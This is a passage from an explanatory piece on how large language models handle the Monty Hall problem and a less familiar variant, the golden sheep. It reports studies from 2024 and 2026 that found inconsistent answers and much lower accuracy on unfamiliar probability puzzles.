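Avena and colleagues wrote the puzzle to test large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Earlier models were unreliable even on the original. In *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024) gave seven models from 2023 a set of reasoning problems, ten times each, and often got different answers from the same model. Six of the seven named the Monty Hall problem at least once, but recognizing it did not guarantee a correct answer. One version of Llama 2 answered that switching made no difference. Listing the three arrangements, which helps people, did not help the models.

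By 2026 the original puzzle was no longer much of a test for large language models. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) tested eight models, each with and without step-by-step reasoning. Nearly all did almost perfectly on famous paradoxes in their usual wording. On 20 less familiar problems, including the golden sheep, the models averaged 59%, and the best, ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking, scored 84%. The average on ordinary textbook exercises was 96%.

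Several models answered that the player with the golden sheep should switch. Avena and colleagues suggest that the models were repeating the answer to the original puzzle, which is plausible because the two stories are so alike. The researchers do not report how many models made this mistake, and newer models have replaced the ones they tested. Across all 20 problems, models generally did better when they reasoned step by step before answering.
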